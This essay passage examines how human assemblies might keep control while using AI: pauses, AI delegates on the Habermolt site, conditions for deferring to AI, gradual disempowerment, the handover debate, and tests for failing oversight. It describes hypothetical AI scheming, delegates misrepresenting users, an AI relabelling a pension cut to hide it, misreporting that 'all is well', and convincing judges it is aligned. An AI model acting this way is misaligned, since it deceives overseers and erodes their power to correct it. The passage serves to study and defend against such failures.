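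A pause gives people time to decide without requiring them to trust an AI's judgement. But it works only if rivals join it or are far enough behind, and people may die while they wait. Suppose the ageing treatment would save 1,000 people a day, so that a 180-day pause would lead to 180,000 deaths. Suppose also that the treatment has a 5 percent chance of a hidden flaw that would kill one in ten of the 50 million people treated, which is an expected loss of 250,000 lives. Going by expected deaths alone, the pause is worthwhile only if it has a better than 72 percent chance of exposing any such flaw in time.

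Members might reasonably give more weight to avoiding a disaster than this calculation does. They could also treat 50,000 volunteers first, which would save some lives and might reveal the flaw. But neither a short pause nor a short trial would help with a flaw that takes 15 years to appear.

### Separating deliberation from competition

A country that pauses alone may fall behind countries that don't. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, suggests letting AI systems do the competing. They would earn money for people, defend them and keep their options open while people deliberated at their own speed. People would later tell the systems how to use the influence the systems had gained. The country's AI could keep its economy and defences level with its neighbours' while the assembly spent two years deliberating about ageing.

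Christiano accepts that the separation would be incomplete. People can manipulate one another through the same conversations they use to deliberate, so a rival's persuasive AI could still interfere. Bargaining is difficult too. Two groups might promise each other fair treatment while neither knows which will become stronger. But if they negotiate slowly while their AI systems compete at full speed, they may find out which is stronger before they have agreed.

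Wei Dai, a computer scientist, objects that competition may have kept deliberation from going wrong. In his view, good habits of reasoning spread partly through conquest, and partly because societies adopted them to avoid being conquered or left poorer. Without that pressure, these habits might change the way fashions do, because people also use beliefs to signal things about themselves. Someone who had been talked into a bad idea might then ask her AI to make it permanent.

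Christiano agrees that competition provides a useful, if unreliable, check, but he sees little evidence that societies would get permanently worse at reasoning. Dai admits that direct evidence about the far future is hard to find, and points to what he considers a severe decline already under way.

Dai and Christiano also disagree about how much of the future's potential value bad deliberation could lose. Dai thinks it could easily be more than half. Christiano guesses a loss of 10 percent from mistakes that the wisest living people could avoid, and another 10 percent from harder ones. He thinks competition might halve the loss from avoidable mistakes but would do little about the rest. These are personal guesses, and no data could currently settle the disagreement. Even so, Christiano considers the problem about as important as AI alignment, and thinks it gets between a tenth and a hundredth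 as much investment.

Christiano attributes most of the avoidable loss to people locking in a poor view, so he favours restricting some kinds of binding commitment. The assembly could apply that advice whichever man is right. Christiano's proposal is less convincing about time. He imagined people deliberating for ten years or even a generation, but conceded that this might not be realistic. His best guess is that people would first make quick agreements to protect those who deliberate slowly. Somebody would have to negotiate these agreements in a hurry, probably with an AI's help.

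### AI delegates and Habermolt

If members can't attend to 400 decisions, an AI delegate could deliberate for each of them, even while they are asleep. *Habermolt*, published in May 2026, reports on a public website that works this way:

1. An AI agent interviews the user and records what it learns in a "memory", which the user can read and edit.
2. At intervals the user chooses, the agent looks through the open deliberations and joins those on which it thinks it knows her views well enough.
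3. It writes an opinion for her, ranks the group statements that agents have proposed, and may propose one of its own.
4. The website combines the rankings to choose a single statement, and recalculates the result whenever someone joins or makes a change.
5. A weekly email shows the user one of her agent's actions, chosen because an AI judge thinks it may have misrepresented her.

Users can also ask their agent to interview them about a specific topic before it takes part. By the time of the report, the site had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

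The designers had no direct measure of whether an opinion was faithful to its user, so they measured how similar the opinions in each deliberation were. Similarity averaged 0.745 for opinions that agents wrote from memory and 0.649 for those based on a topic interview. In the most extreme case, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same four words. Agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably with a wider range of models, produced opinions just as similar as those from the site's own agents.

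This suggests that models use their own standard answer where they lack information about a person. But only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and users who chose to do one may have had more distinctive views. Agents with longer memories wrote opinions that were, if anything, slightly more alike.

The designers also compared ten ways of producing a group statement, using ten deliberations and two AI judges. Both judges rated the site's own method best at representing the agents' users, but its statements were vague, scoring 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for being specific enough to act on. A single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. The judges' ratings differed sharply on whether that model's statements represented people, which is a good reason to ask the users themselves. One judge rated them above a plain summary 26 percent of the time, and the other did so 87 percent of the time.

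Users rarely corrected their agents. Of the 91 people whose agents ran on the site and had submitted an opinion, only eight had revised one. Correcting an agent's memory changed its future opinions but not its past ones. It was also unclear from an edit whether the agent had misrepresented the user's view or the user had changed their mind.

A delegate can therefore drift from its member by starting with the model's view where it has no information about hers, or by defending an opinion she gave up months ago. She may also read what it wrote and come to agree with it, so that their views would match again even though the delegate had become no better at representing her.

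Errors are most dangerous when delegates share them. Suppose 55 of the 100 members favour a lottery and 45 favour treating the oldest first, and delegates get the preferences of a fifth of the members wrong. If the mistakes are equally common on both sides, the lottery still wins, about 53 to 47. If all 20 mistakes count lottery supporters as favouring the oldest, because that is the model's standard answer, the lottery loses 35 to 65.

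Each member could check her delegate by voting on 20 of its randomly chosen decisions herself before seeing how it voted. If it misrepresents her on one decision in ten, she has about an 88 percent chance of catching at least one mistake. Organisers could pool these checks to find out whether the mistakes all lean the same way. A delegate should also be able to abstain, and organisers should count abstentions instead of requiring it to vote.

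### Deferring to the AI's own judgement

A delegate is meant to express what a member thinks. People who defer to an AI accept its own judgement about what to do. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers handing over nearly all the work of building later AI systems, managing their risks and making strategic decisions. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expects people to find it increasingly uncompetitive not to defer. It sets several conditions for doing so more safely:

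- The AI is not secretly working against people.
- It pursues their interests even on long, open-ended tasks whose results they can't check.
- It has good judgement in subjects where it gets little or no feedback.
- A group of people, or an institution that people ultimately run, can still correct it.
- People keep the long-run decisions that depend on values, such as how to govern Earth.
- The AI is only slightly more capable than the work requires.

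Redwood Research suggests starting with systems no more capable than top human experts, because stronger ones are harder to align and oversee. Even these might work more than 30 times as fast as people. Redwood Research hopes that a good enough first system would make its successors wiser and better aligned. If the start is good, it tentatively gives the AI a better than 90 percent chance of managing the risks with perhaps a month's lead over outside dangers.

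Most of the difficulty is in getting that good start. The estimate assumes that someone has already solved the problem of AI systems scheming against people. Redwood Research says deferring in a rush would carry huge risks, and it would much prefer to buy more time. A superintelligence is also far above the recommended level. The assembly could follow the advice by deferring on only a few types of task at first, and by asking a weaker, better-tested system whether to accept the stronger one's judgement on each type.

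### Losing influence without a takeover

People could do all of this carefully and still end up with very little say. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that small improvements in AI can weaken human influence without any system seizing power. People influence the economy, culture and the state partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and buying, and partly because all three need people. A government that depends on taxes from workers has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content. If AI does the work, that reason weakens, and votes may not be enough to replace it. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* adds that preventing AI systems from seeking power would not rule out this loss of influence.

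Suppose the ageing programme's AI first schedules appointments, then runs the clinics, and finally calculates pensions and taxes. Each step saves money and no single step takes away a vote. Ten years later, the assembly can still vote to stop the programme, but nobody knows how to pay pensions without the AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse think competition could force people to take such steps whether or not the steps leave them better off in the long run.

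One reply is that children and retired people already have influence without working, but they don't show what would happen if society needed nobody's work, because they mostly depend on a society that needs their parents, their children or their own past work. A stronger reply is that AI systems could protect people's interests even if nobody needed their labour, as Christiano proposes. That would work only if the systems stayed faithful and people kept the power to replace them.

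*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. A pause, a war or a public revolt could break that trend, but it might come too late if people had already lost the skills to run things themselves. Kulveit and colleagues describe a plausible mechanism, but nobody can yet say how quickly it would work or when people could no longer reverse it.

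### Whether to hand over control

Some people think humanity should hand over control. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's if people had first satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned. They could then ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". If such an AI were wiser and kinder than any government, insisting on human control would mean accepting avoidable suffering. An AI company employee told Teslo that he didn't prefer handover, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence existed and thought it was better than everyone dying.

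Teslo objects that most of humanity has never consented to this, and that it is hard to see what democracy would mean afterwards. People might live comfortably in a civilisation whose direction they no longer chose. She also doubts that people could establish whether the AI was benevolent, and sees no satisfying account of how they would remain useful to one another.

Her point about benevolence is the hardest for Alexander to answer, because his argument assumes people have already satisfied themselves that the AI is aligned. A system far more capable than its judges might convince them of that whether or not it was true. If they were wrong, they would have given up the means to correct the mistake. Her objection about consent would remain even if they were right, although people could partly answer it by voting for handover and keeping a way to reverse it.

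In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that handover is not a good solution, but thinks every proposed alternative he knows of, except not building superintelligence, is worse or too unstable to last. He discusses the computer scientist Boaz Barak's hope that people could stay in control by using AI to monitor AI, but notes that this would require a cap on the speed of progress, which Barak doesn't know a good way to set. Teslo shows why people would want to keep control, but doesn't explain how slow institutions could keep it against fast competitors.

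Nobody has measured how many AI researchers support handover. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) relays Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports it. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has rejected handover. Mowshowitz finds this consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements, while Williams thinks it conflicts with Amodei's writing.

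### Sorting decisions

The assembly can decide some questions itself and hand over the rest. To sort them, it can ask whether the country could undo a decision, how much harm a mistake would do before it was corrected, and whether people who agreed on all the facts would still disagree about the answer.

| | Easy to undo and low stakes | Hard to undo or high stakes |
|---|---|---|
| **Values matter a lot** | A small panel of members or their delegates decides for a limited time | The assembly decides, and the AI waits |
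| **Values matter little** | The AI decides, and people check a random sample | The AI recommends, and independent experts test the proposal on a small scale first |

A decision is easy to undo only if people can notice a mistake and stop it quickly. Suppose the clinics treat 10,000 new patients a day. If a fault takes 60 days to notice, the assembly takes 45 days to meet, and the clinics take five days to stop, 1.1 million people will have received the faulty treatment. An automatic stop would remove the 45-day wait and reduce the number to 650,000. Also limiting the clinics to 1,000 new patients a day would reduce it to 65,000. The assembly can therefore make some decisions safer to delegate by slowing their effects, without meeting more often.

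Whoever sorts the decisions has a lot of power. If the AI calls a pension cut a "technical adjustment", members may never see it. Staff can sort the decisions themselves, since all 400 would take 100 hours a year at 15 minutes each. Any ten members should be able to move a decision up to the assembly. Staff should also look for small decisions that add up, such as 20 dose increases that each seem too minor to mention.

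### Expiry dates and reopening

Applied to the ageing plan, the rule might give these results:

| Decision | Who decides | Expires after | Reopens early if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start treating the public | Assembly | 2 years | Deaths exceed the limit that members set |
| Treat the oldest first or hold a lottery | Assembly | 3 years | Any age group's expected wait passes ten years |
| Limit births | Assembly | 10 years | Births differ from the forecast by a tenth |
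| Change the standard dose | Medical experts, on the AI's advice | 6 months | A new side effect appears |
| Choose where the next clinic opens | AI | 3 months | One region waits twice as long as the average |
| Make the treatment's effects heritable | Nobody yet | Review in 5 years | Members may bring the review forward, but the AI may not |

The assembly also has to decide what happens when a decision expires. If the programme continues, the expiry date has little effect, but if treatment stops overnight, patients may die. A sensible default is to take no new patients and keep treating existing ones. But expiry can't undo everything. A couple who put off having children because they expected to stay young could be too old by the time the programme ends.

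An assembly that settles eight decisions a year, each lasting five years, can keep only 40 in force. From the sixth year, renewals would leave it no time for new decisions. A panel of members drawn by lot could renew uncontroversial decisions, leaving the full assembly to handle those where a warning condition has been met or a fifth of members object.

Decisions should also not be too easy to reopen, because someone could keep forcing votes until one went their way. If each new vote had a 10 percent chance of reversing a decision through luck or fatigue, someone who forced ten votes would have about a 65 percent chance of winning at least one. Members should therefore vote again only when there is new evidence or their own considered views have changed. Pausing the programme should be easier than expanding it. People outside the programme should measure the warning conditions, so that the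 AI can't keep a decision closed by reporting that all is well.

### Signs that human control is failing

An assembly that approves every recommendation may have an excellent adviser, or it may have stopped judging. Suppose members working on their own, with enough time, would refuse one recommendation in 20. They would then have about a 5 percent chance of approving 60 in a row. After a run like that, organisers should give a separate group the same recommendations without the AI's advice and see how many it refuses. They could also include a few proposals that experts know are bad, and withdraw them before they take effect.

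Other warning signs can appear while the votes still look healthy. Members may spend less and less time on each decision, or give reasons that repeat the AI's wording. Their delegates' opinions may grow more alike while hardly anyone corrects them, as happened on Habermolt. More decisions may go through as emergencies, or stay in force past their expiry dates because nobody had time to review them.

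The most serious sign would be that the assembly could no longer refuse the AI's proposals without causing serious harm. Organisers can test this by having staff run one region's clinics and pensions without the AI for a week each year, with doctors ready to step in. If the staff can't do it, the assembly should stop giving the AI new work until they can.
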